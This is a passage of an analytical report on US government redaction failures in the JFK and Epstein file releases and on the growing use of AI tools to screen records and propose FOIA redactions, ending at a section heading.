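In his order of 23 January 2025, Trump called further redaction of the Kennedy files inconsistent with the public interest. On 18 March the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced that about 80,000 pages would be released "with no redactions". According to ODNI's *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released* (2025), Director Tulsi Gabbard had told the agencies to give the National Archives their unredacted records for immediate release.

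NARA put 1,123 records (32,000 pages) online that day and another 1,059 (31,400 pages) that night. The rest of the 80,000 pages were apparently available only in person at first. Haslett and Brennan (2025), in *Released JFK files reveal Social Security numbers of former staffers*, reported for ABC News that many, but not all, of the old redactions were gone. At two minutes a page, reading the online pages would take about 2,100 hours, or one day for 88 people reading around the clock.

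Reporters at The Washington Post found the Social Security numbers of more than 200 people in the files and soon raised the count to more than 400. The numbers appeared about 3,500 times, including many duplicates, according to the National Law Review's *Personal Information Released in JFK Files* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Former congressional staffers' social security numbers leaked in JFK files* (2025) reported that many of the numbers belonged to former staff of two congressional committees that investigated the intelligence agencies and the assassination in the 1970s. One document listed more than two dozen people who had applied for security clearances in the 1990s to work on the Kennedy records.

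Nobody knew at first how many of these people were alive. More than 80 had birth dates between 1930 and 1952. The files also included the birth dates and birthplaces of two who were alive, Joseph diGenova, 80, and Christopher Pyle, 86. Those details make a Social Security number much more useful to a thief.

Many of the documents had been public for years with Social Security numbers blacked out, and the new versions revealed them. Archivists had therefore already done the difficult work of finding the numbers. If the files recorded why each passage was redacted, staff could have lifted the redactions that protected secrets and kept those that protected people's privacy.

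As at the Pentagon, whether these were errors depends on which rule one applies. Publishing the numbers followed from a literal reading of "no redactions" but went against NARA's own screening practice. The White House treated their publication as a problem to fix, but did not answer when the Associated Press asked why the numbers had been uncovered.

The National Archives began searching the files for Social Security numbers on 19 March, the day after it published them. It planned to send what it found to the Social Security Administration, which would work out who was alive and issue new numbers. The government offered credit monitoring in the meantime, according to the Associated Press' *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy their personal information* (2025). A new number should limit the damage, but exposed birth dates can't be changed. On 27 March the National Law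 Review wrote that people could still see the exposed numbers online or in person. On the same day, the National Archives (2025) published an account of the release that praised staff for releasing more than 80,000 pages in under 24 hours and did not mention the exposed Social Security numbers.

DiGenova, a former Trump campaign lawyer who planned to sue NARA, blamed incompetent reviewers and did not think haste played a part. Davisson thought officials had ignored the normal safeguards, and doubted that any agency could have reviewed so many pages in the time allowed. Davisson's explanation fits the evidence better. A careless reviewer might overlook a number, but would have no reason to uncover one that a colleague had already blacked out, unless told to uncover everything.

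Even a small check could have caught the problem in time. If 1,000 of the pages contained a Social Security number, a random sample of 400 would have included about six of those pages. Ten people could have read the sample in under an hour and a half.

### What Gabbard said about AI

On 10 June 2025 Gabbard told an Amazon Web Services (AWS) conference that the government had released "tens of thousands of documents" about the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Gabbard said AI tools had made this much faster than having "humans go through and look at every single one of these pages". The official transcript, ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), contains one example of what the tools looked for: anything that "might be sensitive for living family members to be made aware of".

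Gabbard attributed this work to the Director's Initiatives Group, a team within ODNI. Her remark is good evidence that the team used AI on at least some of the assassination files, and it strongly implies that people did not read every page. Gabbard did not name the software, describe its instructions or explain how anyone checked its output.

Gabbard also did not mention Social Security numbers. The example about family members sounds more like painful facts about a relative than a committee lawyer's Social Security number. It was only an example, so the team may also have asked the software to look for other personal data, but the transcript doesn't show that the team did so.

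It is also unclear whether the team used AI before the March release. By June the government had published files on both Kennedys, and Gabbard did not distinguish between them. In April ODNI had said the team's job was to prepare the files on Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr., which agencies had never digitised. It contrasted these with the John F. Kennedy files, which agencies had identified long ago under the 1992 law. This suggests the team did most of its AI work on the later releases. But nearly eight weeks passed between Trump's order and the March release, enough time to run a program over the earlier files too.

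Gabbard's wording was fairly loose, so it can't settle the matter. The March release contained 2,182 records and the first Robert Kennedy release about 10,000 pages, so by "tens of thousands of documents" she probably meant pages.

In *Tulsi Gabbard says she used AI to decide which JFK assassination files*, a report for The Independent, Baio connected the remark to the exposed numbers. According to the headline, AI helped decide which files to release. This goes further than the transcript, though Baio acknowledged in the article that AI's role was unclear. NARA separately planned to try generative AI on Kennedy material, but ExecutiveGov described that project as a way to improve search.

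The White House said that NARA began looking for Social Security numbers only after the March release. A simple explanation is that the instruction to publish without redactions exposed the numbers, and no person or program was assigned to redact them again. If so, the exposure is not evidence of how well the AI worked. A less simple possibility is that a program looked for the numbers before the release, and either it missed them on a huge scale or someone ignored its results.

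### The Robert Kennedy files

On 18 April 2025, a month after the first release, the government published about 10,000 pages on the 1968 assassination of Senator Robert F. Kennedy. This time it redacted Social Security and taxpayer numbers, according to ODNI's *Director Gabbard and Secretary Kennedy Statement on Release of Previously Classified Senator* (2025). ODNI again promised "maximum transparency", so it evidently thought redacting the numbers was consistent with that policy.

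Gabbard's team, NARA and other agencies scanned these pages by hand, so someone handled every sheet but may not have read it. ODNI did not say whether people or software had found the numbers, or estimate how many they had missed. The job was much smaller than the March one, at about 330 hours if each page took two minutes, but the decision to redact the numbers at all was probably the more important change.

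### NARA's own test of AI

By the March release, NARA had been working for about a year on software to screen records for personal information. Slides from the National Archives (2024) listed a pilot project to flag such information in digitised records, and the agency's AI goals (National Archives, 2024) included redacting it before publication. NARA's online catalogue had nearly 240 million digitised pages by October 2023, according to FedScoop's *National Archives getting a big boost from AI to transform its search* (2024). Reading them all at two minutes a page would take one person about 4,400 years of work, so NARA can hardly screen them without software.

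Scry AI's *AI Use Cases in National Archives and Records Admin*, a software company's summary of an earlier NARA inventory, gives the most detailed description of the pilot. The pilot screens records already in the catalogue and those waiting to be added for details such as Social Security numbers and birth dates. It gives each document a weighted score so that staff can deal with the most sensitive ones first. As a hypothetical example, if a Social Security number counted for ten points and a birth date for three, a personnel form with both would go ahead of a letter with only a birth date. This is a sensible way to order the work, but a document with one exposed Social Security number could wait a long time behind documents with fifty.

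The National Archives' current *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, from February 2026, still describes the project as a pilot in progress. NARA is comparing a custom model on AWS with Google Cloud's built-in service and will choose between them based on test results. NARA does not seem to have published an accuracy figure for either. A separate project to find and redact records for FOIA requests has not started.

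Gulam Shakir, NARA's chief AI officer, wrote in the *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) that every AI system that helps with records review must go through "a human-in-the-loop validation process", meaning that people check the results. Staff also may not put personal data into the agency's general AI assistant, so an archivist can't paste in a page and ask whether it contains anything private. The plan covers only NARA and would not have applied to any tool that Gabbard's team used.

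The plan does not specify what the human must check, although this determines which errors the review can catch. In a redaction system that AWS describes for public agencies, software can automatically redact text that it identifies as personal data with more than 90% confidence, and an expert then checks the highlighted areas. A check limited to flagged material can catch text redacted by mistake but not personal data that the software missed.

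Human screening can also fail, even on a small job. Later in 2025, NARA's personnel records centre released a copy of the military records of Mikie Sherrill, then a member of Congress, with very few redactions. The Society of American Archivists condemned both this release and the exposure of personal data in the Kennedy files, and said there was "no excuse" for either.

### Why numbers are easier to find than names

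A Social Security number is usually written as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. Very little else has that format, so a one-line search can find almost every clearly typed number without AI, but other personal details have no such pattern to search for.

| Detail | What software can look for | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number with hyphens | The 3-2-4 pattern of digits | A bad scan breaks the pattern |
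| Social Security number without hyphens | Nine digits near a label such as "Soc. Sec. No." | File numbers can look the same |
| Name | Capital letters, titles and the surrounding sentence | The page may not show whether the person is alive |
| Medical detail | Names of illnesses, drugs and hospitals | People write around the subject |
| Handwritten note | Whatever text the software can make out | There may be no usable text to search |

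Social Security numbers are much harder for a program to detect when they are written without hyphens. Some combinations are never issued, such as those beginning with 000 or 9, but excluding them still leaves about 89% of all nine-digit numbers. Social Security numbers also have no check digit, the extra digit that lets a computer recognise a mistyped credit card number. The program therefore has to rely on nearby words, but in a table of staff the label may appear only at the top of the column.

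Old scans make even the easy cases harder. Software must first turn the image of a page into text, and Shakir listed errors from this step among NARA's main obstacles to using AI. *Featured 2025 JFK Records Releases*, a guide from the Mary Ferrell Foundation, which runs an online archive of assassination records, warns that many of the Kennedy documents are of such poor quality that searches are unlikely to find them. The later search may therefore also have missed some exposed numbers.

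Suppose the software misreads 2% of digits as letters, such as O for 0 or S for 5. A strict search would then miss about one in six Social Security numbers, since one misread digit breaks the pattern. In the Kennedy files, each person's number appeared eight or nine times on average. If the misreadings were independent, a search would almost certainly find at least one copy of a number that appeared nine times, which is enough to identify and warn its owner. But it would find all nine copies only about 19% of the time, and a single missed copy leaves the number exposed. NARA could find many of the missed copies by searching again for near matches to every number it had already found.

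Names are difficult to screen because only some of them need protection. Software can recognise most typed names, but redacting them all would make a history of the assassination unreadable. Which names to protect depends on whether the person is alive, what the document reveals and what is already public. A language model can use the surrounding text to distinguish a senator from a private witness, but it can't reliably determine from a 1977 memo whether the witness is alive today. Failing to redact a name can do at least as much harm as failing to redact a number, as it did when the release of the Epstein files exposed victims.

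A record can reveal medical details without using medical words. For example, a supervisor might write that an employee "went away for a rest after the trouble in March". A colleague would have understood this, but a search for the names of illnesses would miss it. A language model is more likely to catch it, but may also wrongly flag a mention of an ordinary holiday.

Screening software can miss personal data in handwriting. If the software can't read a note in the margin, it may produce nonsense or nothing, and a program that looks only at the text will find no personal data on the page. The page then gets the same result as one that is safe to publish. A screening system therefore needs to record how well it could read each page and send the ones it couldn't read to a person.

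## The Epstein files: a mass review done mainly by people

The Kennedy release exposed private details because officials had ordered agencies to publish the files without redactions. Ten months later the Justice Department published a much larger collection, but first it told hundreds of lawyers to black out victims' names. The files concerned Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges, and Ghislaine Maxwell, who is serving 20 years for helping him abuse underage girls. People seem to have made most of the redactions, so the case gives some idea of how well humans do a job that agencies increasingly want to give to software.

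### What the law required

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which President Trump signed on 19 November 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish almost everything it held on Epstein and Maxwell. The department could withhold details that would identify victims, images of child sexual abuse, injury or death, properly classified information, and material that would jeopardise an active investigation. It could not redact anything to spare someone embarrassment, even a government official or a foreign dignitary. Reviewers could therefore make a mistake by leaving a victim's name visible, which counts as a missed item, or by redacting a name to protect someone's reputation, which counts as a false removal.

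The Department of Justice published a first batch by the deadline and nearly 30,000 more pages a few days later, according to CBS News' *Justice Department watchdog launches probe into compliance with Epstein files law*, but most of the files were not ready. The department's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 30 January, reports that staff gathered more than 6 million pages from the FBI, prosecutors in Florida and New York, and the department's inspector general. Many of the pages were duplicates, because staff deliberately collected more than they needed and offices had been copying files to one another for two decades. The 30 January release brought the published total to nearly 3.5 million pages.

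### How the review worked

Reviewers followed the Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), a memo dated 4 January. They first tagged each document as covered by the Act, not covered, a duplicate, in a foreign language, or impossible to open. They then read each covered document for anything they had to hide, marked the redactions in the review software and selected a legal reason for them.

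The department gave reviewers a confidential list of victims' names, which the software highlighted on the page. According to the memo, the highlighting would miss misspelled names and mark some people who were not victims, and it did not work on spreadsheets or images. Reviewers therefore had to check other names against the list themselves. They also had to notice anything else that could identify a victim, such as a relative's name, a former employer or a television show on which the victim had appeared.

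A few witnesses had testified at Maxwell's trial under first names so common that the department left them off the list. Reviewers had to judge from context whether a first name in an email referred to one of these witnesses. In pictures, they had to hide the face of every woman except Maxwell and well-known public figures, because nobody could tell from a photo who was a victim.

More than 500 people did the first reading. A second group of 40 attorneys, many of them privacy specialists, checked samples of that work and told the first group about common mistakes. Some of the files were under court orders in New York, and prosecutors there did three more checks on most of those. The prosecutors reviewed every document in which a search found a known victim's name, all especially sensitive types of document, such as victims' statements, and a random sample of the rest. For the Florida files,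 36 attorneys did the first review and another 10 did the second. The files were then searched for sensitive information.

This process was more elaborate than the ones the Pentagon and the health agencies used for their web pages, though there was not much time to carry it out. It included a written rule, a way to ask questions, second readers and, for some files, both a name search and a random sample.

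### A thousand pages a day

Lawyers in the department's Criminal Division joined the review in early January with a quota of 1,000 pages a day each. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) reported that more than two-thirds of the division's 232 reviewers failed to meet the quota. On 8 January the division reviewed just over 200,000 pages, or about 860 per person.

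Over an eight-hour day, a quota of 1,000 pages allows about 29 seconds per page. At two minutes a page, a reviewer would finish only 240. Many pages need almost no time, and a reviewer could dismiss a long duplicate with one tag, so the important pages probably got more than 29 seconds. Even so, the quota made it difficult to do the "careful review of the entire document" that the memo called for.

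Managers had clear reasons to set such a quota. Reading 6 million pages at two minutes each takes 200,000 hours, or 50 working days for 500 people. At 1,000 pages a day each, the same people would need 12 days. The department had already missed its deadline, and many of the reviewers had their own criminal cases waiting. Lawyers in the National Security Division had to finish two batches a day before they could return to their usual work.

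The second readers were also short of time. If the 40 attorneys read as fast as the 500 first reviewers and for as many days, they could have covered only about 8% of the pages. The department has not published how many pages they checked or how many errors they found. If any of the samples they checked were random, the results would be the best available measure of the first reviewers' accuracy.

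### What the reviewers missed

The lowest count of people harmed comes from a Wall Street Journal review, carried in To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*, which found that the release had exposed the names of at least 43 victims. Hill (2026), in *Epstein files* for ABC News, reported that two lawyers for victims, Brittany Henderson and Brad Edwards, told the court that the release had exposed the names or personal information of nearly 100 survivors. The two figures are compatible because the first is a minimum and the second also includes people identified by other details.

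Many of the errors were on pages where reviewers should have been most alert. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* reports that the department released some police reports with no redactions, and that these named victims who had never come forward. Oversight Democrats (2026), the minority members of a House committee, found a document that showed one child victim's name 20 times and an email that listed 32 child victims with only one name blacked out.

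*Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) describes similar failures with images. New York Times reporters found dozens of photos of naked young people whose faces were visible. The Associated Press (AP) found more than 100 pictures of one young woman, all almost fully blacked out except the last, which showed her face. If one person handled the whole set, they had already followed the rule a hundred times, so clearer instructions would not have helped.

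In some files, reviewers or someone before them had covered the right words without deleting them. A PDF usually stores its text separately from anything drawn on top, so anyone can copy a name from under a black rectangle and paste it into another program unless a proper redaction tool has deleted the letters. In December, readers found they could copy hidden text from a court exhibit about Epstein's estate, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. The department later told Congress that it had published outside documents with whatever redactions they already had, so someone outside the department may have drawn those boxes. But the AP found more text in the January release that a double click would reveal.

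### What they hid without good reason

Reviewers also blacked out harmless words. An AP story in The Independent describes a newspaper caption about a nativity scene showing "Jesus, Mary and (REDACTED)". Someone also apparently redacted a dog's name from an email about an hour's walk and a bath.

Other redactions were more serious because they hid people around Epstein. A House committee report cited an email from Epstein that mentioned a "torture video" and had the recipient's name blacked out. Members of Congress who saw the original said the recipient was an Emirati businessman, according to Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). The reviewer may have been following instructions. The memo required staff to hide nearly everyone's email address, which would have hidden the recipient's identity if the message identified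 the recipient only by an address.

The largest group of disputed redactions is about 200,000 pages that the department redacted or withheld as legally privileged, for example because they contained lawyers' advice or internal discussion. Privilege is not among the five exceptions that the memo quotes from the Act. The Act also specifically requires the department to publish its internal communications about whether to charge Epstein, which privilege would normally protect. If the Act overrides privilege, many of those pages are false removals, and they far outnumber all the mistakes with names. Otherwise, the department may have been right to redact or withhold most of them.

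The duplicates are good evidence of how much reviewers' decisions differed. The files contain six copies of a Justice Department presentation about the Epstein case, and OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) reported that each copy has different information blacked out. At least five of the six must therefore differ from the correct version. Reviewers should have tagged repeated copies as duplicates and moved on, but with 500 people working on separate batches, most would not have known that a colleague had already seen a document. Software can match identical files almost instantly and find near-identical ones by comparing their text, so it could have sent all six copies to the same person.

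### How high was the error rate?

The only official figure came from Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, who told ABC on 1 February that the errors affected ".001 percent of all the materials". In a release of 3 million pages, that would be 30 pages. The next day the department told two judges that it had taken down "several thousand documents and media". Blanche may have confused a proportion of 0.001, which is 0.1%, with a percentage.

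| Source of the figure | Pages affected | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Blanche, 1 February | about 30 | 0.001% |
| Department's letter, 2 February, assuming 3,000 single-page documents | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| CBS News count of pages offline, late February | 65,500 | 2.4% |

None of these is a true error rate. The department took down some documents for other reasons, including ones that named three brothers on trial in an unrelated case, and it may have removed a long document because of one name. But the counts leave out every exposed name that nobody had yet noticed. They show only that Blanche's figure was too low, probably by a factor of 100 or more.

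Even an accurate figure for the share of pages with errors would be a poor measure, because most of the 3 million pages presumably do not mention a victim. Recall, the share of victims' identifying details that reviewers hid, is more useful. If 100,000 pages named a victim and reviewers missed the name on 3,000 of them, the error rate over the whole release would be 0.1%, but recall would be only 97%.

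As with the Social Security numbers in the Kennedy files, one visible copy of a name may be enough to do the harm. If reviewers hide each copy with probability *r*, and the name appears on *k* pages, the chance that at least one copy stays visible is

chance of exposure = 1 − *r*^*k*

This assumes that each miss is independent of the others.

| Share of copies hidden | Name on 10 pages | Name on 100 pages | Name on 1,000 pages |
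|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If 1,000 people's names each appeared on 100 pages and reviewers hid 99.9% of the copies, about 100 copies would stay visible. They would be on only 0.003% of 3 million pages, but they would name about 95 different people. An official could therefore give a tiny percentage in good faith while nearly 100 people were afraid to leave home. A single page can also expose many people, as the email with 32 names did when it exposed 31 children, yet it would count as only one page.

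The real errors were more concentrated than in this example. The lawyers described thousands of failures affecting about 100 people, or dozens per person. One woman said she had received death threats after 51 entries included her banking details. Errors that cluster like this often have a shared cause, such as a name missing from the list or an entire report nobody redacted.

### How victims and the department found the errors

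Edwards told the Journal that he and Henderson had alerted the department within an hour of the release. The department asked victims to report problems to a dedicated email address. In practice, victims had to search the files themselves and send a link for each document that exposed them, and some sent more than 100 links.

The lawyers said that the department had not done even a basic keyword search for victims' names to check its redactions. The department's letter does describe name searches in New York and Florida, but it does not mention a final search of the whole release. The New York search covered only material under court orders, and the Florida search covered that office's files. The timing of the searches also matters. Staff can find pages that need a redaction by searching the original files, but to find redactions that failed, including black boxes with copyable text underneath,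 they need to search the finished PDFs.

A final search for names would have been far more effective than another random sample. If 0.1% of pages exposed someone, a sample of 400 would have a 67% chance of containing none of them. A search would have checked every page with readable text, though it would have missed photographs, bad scans and nicknames. Many of the names that reporters found were apparently typed in full.

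By 2 February the department had taken down nearly all the material victims had reported and a "substantial number" of other documents its own staff had found. Under a new procedure, staff would remove a document as soon as a victim reported it, decide what to redact, and put a corrected copy online, "ideally within 24 to 36 hours". A New York judge scheduled a hearing on the lawyers' request for action, then cancelled it when Henderson reported progress.

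Three days later the department told the court that victims and their lawyers had supplied new names, nicknames and email addresses, and that staff were searching for these too, according to Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026). This was a sensible use of complaints, because one complaint could lead staff to many other documents with the same mistake. The new names also show that the original list was incomplete.

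### What stayed offline, and what stayed exposed

Removing a document protects the people it names, but it also hides everything else in it until a corrected copy appears. In late February, CBS News found more than 47,000 files missing from the department's site, leaving about 2.7 million pages. Most of the problems had become known at the start of the month, so many of those files had probably been offline for much longer than 36 hours. The department said it had released nearly 3.5 million pages, and the missing files don't explain the gap between the two totals. CBS and the department may have counted pages differently.

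DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, gives a much higher number of removals. Its reporters downloaded more than 800,000 files by mid-February and compared them with a copy that volunteers had saved in the first days. For each file they calculated a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If a file had the same name in both copies but a different hash, it had been edited. The reporters concluded that more than 500,000 of the original files were gone.

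DW's count is over ten times the CBS figure, and only part of the difference is easy to explain. DW noted that files were disappearing and coming back days later, so the department may have restored many of them before CBS counted. DW also found the site difficult to download, and any file its program failed to collect would look like a removal. The CBS figure is probably the better estimate of how many files stayed offline, while DW's may be closer to the number unavailable at one moment.

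Withdrawing files is a weak remedy for exposed names because the volunteers' copy still contains the names of abuse victims, and the department can't take it back. Saved copies of health pages, by contrast, helped doctors recover guidance that the government had removed.

In July 2026, six months after the release, DW reported that dozens of files on the department's site still contained names, faces or email addresses that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants. In a transcript of one survivor's testimony, reviewers had redacted the survivor's name on every page but the last, where a lawyer said it while thanking her. The site also had two copies of a call to a tip line. One had a bleep over the caller's phone number, but the other included the caller's full name and contact details. The department did not respond to DW's questions.

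DW's reporters examined thousands of the more than 800,000 files, so the total number of exposures could be much larger than the number they found. But they probably looked where they expected problems, so their result can't be scaled up to the whole collection.

### The department's explanation

The department blamed "technical or human error" without saying how many mistakes were of each kind. In a letter on the day of the release, it had warned that "inconsistencies will likely exist" because of the number of pages, duplicates and reviewers, and the "necessity for manual review". It also said that staff had spent virtually all their time on protecting victims. Blanche described the errors as sporadic and said that the department had corrected each one immediately when a victim or lawyer reported it.

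One part of this explanation is persuasive. The list of victims changed during the review, as lawyers sent in more names and the department decided that some people on the list were not victims. At least when the department dropped a name, reviewers applied the change only to documents they had not yet read. This could explain why a name was blacked out in one copy of a document and visible in another. Checking all the finished documents against the current list would have fixed much of the problem, and computers do this task well. But the changing list does not explain why the department exposed people whose names it had known for years.

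Some survivors doubted that these were accidents. Annie Farmer, who testified against Maxwell, told NPR that the failures felt intentional, and the lawyers wrote that no "conceivable degree of institutional incompetence" could explain them. The errors fit haste better, because the same release exposed Epstein's entire credit card number and a jail worker's Social Security number, and hid the name of Joseph in a nativity scene. None of these would serve a plan to intimidate victims. The House committee, which has a Republican majority, also thought speed was the likely cause of the missed redactions. Haste is a less convincing explanation for the hidden names of Epstein's associates, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether anyone hid them on purpose. Blanche has denied that the department protected anybody.

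### Whether software made any of the redactions

The memo and the letter describe only simple software that highlighted listed names and searched for words. Neither mentions a classifier, a language model or any tool that redacted text by itself, and the letter refers repeatedly to manual work. The department has an AI tool for redacting video, but neither document mentions staff using it on the roughly 2,000 videos in the release.

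One account contradicts this. In *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, a story for a local news site in Massachusetts, Keough (2025) reported that AI had searched nearly all the documents and that dozens of attorneys were checking AI redactions for errors. The story cites several unnamed federal prosecutors. It says that two products, Veritone's aiWARE and an in-house system for consolidating records, often failed on large collections.

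No other outlet seems to have confirmed this. The story appeared on 24 December, before the January memo and before most of the reviewers joined, so even if it is right about the first releases, it may not apply to the 3 million pages that followed. The government document it quotes on human oversight is about transcribing phone calls, not redacting files. The department's reference to "technical" error could mean a faulty tool of some kind, but it could equally mean that someone used the wrong button to draw a black box.

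The mistakes alone don't show whether a person or a program made them. Blacking out "Joseph" looks like something a program would do if a listed victim or relative had that name. But the highlighter would have marked the word too, and a tired lawyer with 29 seconds might have accepted the suggestion. A log of who or what applied each redaction would show which happened, but the department has not published one.

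### The audit

On 23 April 2026 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, opened an audit. Its *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance* lists three subjects: how the department collected and released the files, how it decided what to redact or withhold, and how it handled problems after publication. The office promised a public report, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

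Others have had limited power to step in. A federal judge in New York declined to appoint an independent supervisor for the release because the court had no jurisdiction over how the department carried out the Act, according to IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Offers No Epstein Files Update 11 Months After Legal Deadline* (2026). In July several members of Congress introduced a bill that would let survivors and state governments sue the department for violating the Act. The House Oversight Committee (2026) recommended in its own report on 10 November that survivors be given access to their unredacted records.

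The inspector general can ask for the second readers' samples, the search logs and the record of who made each redaction. Auditors could use these to estimate recall for the whole release and to test whether reviewers who met the quota of 1,000 pages a day missed more names than those who didn't.

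## AI redaction of records requested by the public

People did most of the redaction in the Epstein files, in one huge batch and under a deadline. Offices that answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) redact records every day, and several are beginning to let AI propose the redactions. They have published almost nothing about how often the AI's proposals are wrong.

### From request to lawsuit

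An agency has 20 working days to respond to a FOIA request, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Staff search for records that match the request, set aside any that are irrelevant, and read the rest for material that FOIA's nine exemptions cover. They black out those passages, usually mark each one with the exemption number, and release what is left.

A requester who thinks the agency withheld too much can appeal within the agency, which should then review the records again. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal ombudsman for FOIA, can mediate. As a last resort, the requester can sue in federal court, where the agency has to justify what it withheld.

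Agencies have tried AI at most of these steps:

| Step | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the request | Points people to records already online | State Department pilot |
| Search | Combines similar requests into one search | State Department pilot |
| Relevance check | Tags documents as relevant or not | RelativityOne at Customs and Border Protection |
| Redaction | Proposes passages to black out | Google's tool at Customs and Border Protection |
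| Appeal or lawsuit | No known use | None |

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade suing for records on behalf of journalists, proposes a way to rank uses of AI by risk. He puts acknowledging requests, answering questions about their progress and removing duplicates at the low end, because AI is fairly good at these tasks and errors do little harm. He puts decisions "at the core of FOIA" at the high end.

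Agencies want help because they are falling behind. They received 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, more than twice as many as in 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). At the end of the year, 339,671 requests were overdue, 27% more than a year earlier, while the number of full-time FOIA staff had fallen 14% to about 4,800. If each of them works 1,800 hours a year, agencies had 5.3 hours of staff time for each request they closed, down from 9.6 hours in 2015. About half of all requests need no redaction decisions, often because the agency has no matching records, so the others get more time than this average.

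### Why exemptions are hard to automate

Of the requesters whose records went through an exemption review, 19% got everything they asked for, 75% got part of it, and 6% got nothing. Five exemptions account for nearly all the reasons agencies gave for withholding material.

| Exemption | Share of all citations | What it protects | A question the page may not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | Personal privacy | Does the public's interest outweigh this person's privacy? |
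| 7(C) | 25% | Privacy in law enforcement records | Did the agency compile the record for law enforcement? |
| 7(E) | 23% | Law enforcement techniques and guidelines | Is the technique already well known? |
| 3 | 7% | Information that another law keeps secret | Does that law cover this record? |
| 5 | 6% | Internal deliberations and legal advice | Was the decision still open at the time? |

The two privacy exemptions require staff to weigh each person's privacy against the public's interest in knowing the name. Software is good at finding names, but finding a name does not settle whether the agency may withhold it. Suppose a report names a traveller whom officers searched and the senior official who approved the search. The traveller has a strong claim to privacy, but the public has a much better reason to know the official's name, because the official was exercising public power. The agency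 can withhold a name more easily if the record belongs to a law enforcement file.

Exemption 7(E) depends on what a reader could do with the information. Most people know that border officers compare a passport photo with the traveller's face, so releasing a sentence about it would not help anyone break the law. A list of travel patterns that trigger a search could help someone break the law, even if it used similar words.

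Under Exemption 5, a requester can't use FOIA to get a document that the agency could keep from an opponent in court, as the judge explained in *RCFP v. US Customs and Border Protection* (2021). That case concerned records about a summons that Customs and Border Protection had sent to Twitter over an account critical of its policies. The exemption can cover both a lawyer's confidential advice and the opinions that officials exchange before a decision. To apply it to an email, a reviewer may need to know which of the people copied in were lawyers and when the agency made its decision.

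Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record under an exemption must, in most cases, also reasonably foresee that release would harm the interest the exemption protects. For example, a frank memo about the furniture in a closed office might be deliberative even though there is no good reason to withhold it. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part, so the correct answer may be to black out one clause of a paragraph.

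A language model can apply written tests like these, unlike a search that only matches the digit pattern of a Social Security number. But the model needs the surrounding facts, and some of them are in other files or known to whoever wrote the document.

### Customs and Border Protection

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is acquiring an AI tool from Google to recommend redactions. The Washington Post reported the plan in September 2026. CBP expects the tool to cover between 100,000 and 140,000 requests, and its officers will review the recommendations, according to *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents* (Dent, 2026). That is more than the 86,133 requests CBP received in all of fiscal year 2019, according to a sworn statement by one of its Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) officials (Howard, *Howard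 Declaration*).

CBP does not seem to have published an accuracy figure, the instructions it will give the tool, or what its officers must check. What they check matters because an officer who checks only the recommended redactions won't find anything the tool missed, while reading the whole document saves much less time.

CBP's FOIA division already has an AI tool, RelativityOne, for the earlier step of sorting documents by relevance. Lawyers use this kind of document review software in large lawsuits. It "learns" from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag other documents as relevant or irrelevant, according to a 2024 DHS privacy analysis quoted in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*.

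An error in screening documents for relevance can hide more than a bad redaction does. In a hypothetical example, a search returns 10,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant, and the software identifies 450 of those. Unless someone checks the documents it rejected, the other 50 never reach the person doing the redactions. The requester has no blacked-out pages to question and may never learn that the missing documents exist.

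DHS's public inventory of its AI uses includes a tool to "streamline the identification and redaction of sensitive content" in FOIA documents. DHS had not yet deployed the tool when FedScoop wrote about it. No public account seems to link this entry to Google's product, so it may describe a different tool. DHS classed it as not high-impact, which exempts it from the extra safeguards for federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

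Human review is a likely reason for that classification. Just Security, a law and policy site, found that in an earlier inventory DHS seemed to treat a tool as harmless to rights if a person reviewed its output. It also pointed out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision. If officers accept most of a tool's recommendations, those recommendations are surely an important factor in what the public can read. But the White House budget office left FOIA work off its list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, so DHS had room to decide otherwise.

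DHS's description of RelativityOne is harder to defend. A separate DHS inventory of common commercial products lists it as a "knowledge retrieval" system. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that this description omits the software's ability to tag documents automatically, which is the ability most likely to trigger a high-impact review. The privacy analysis shows that the software can do this, but not how often CBP lets it do so without human review.

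DHS plans to buy more of these tools. It has announced that it intends to give the consulting firm Deloitte a contract for customised FOIA software with AI features. Nearly 40 vendors took part in a government showcase of FOIA technology earlier in 2026, and almost 85% of them promoted AI tools.

### The tests at Health and Human Services

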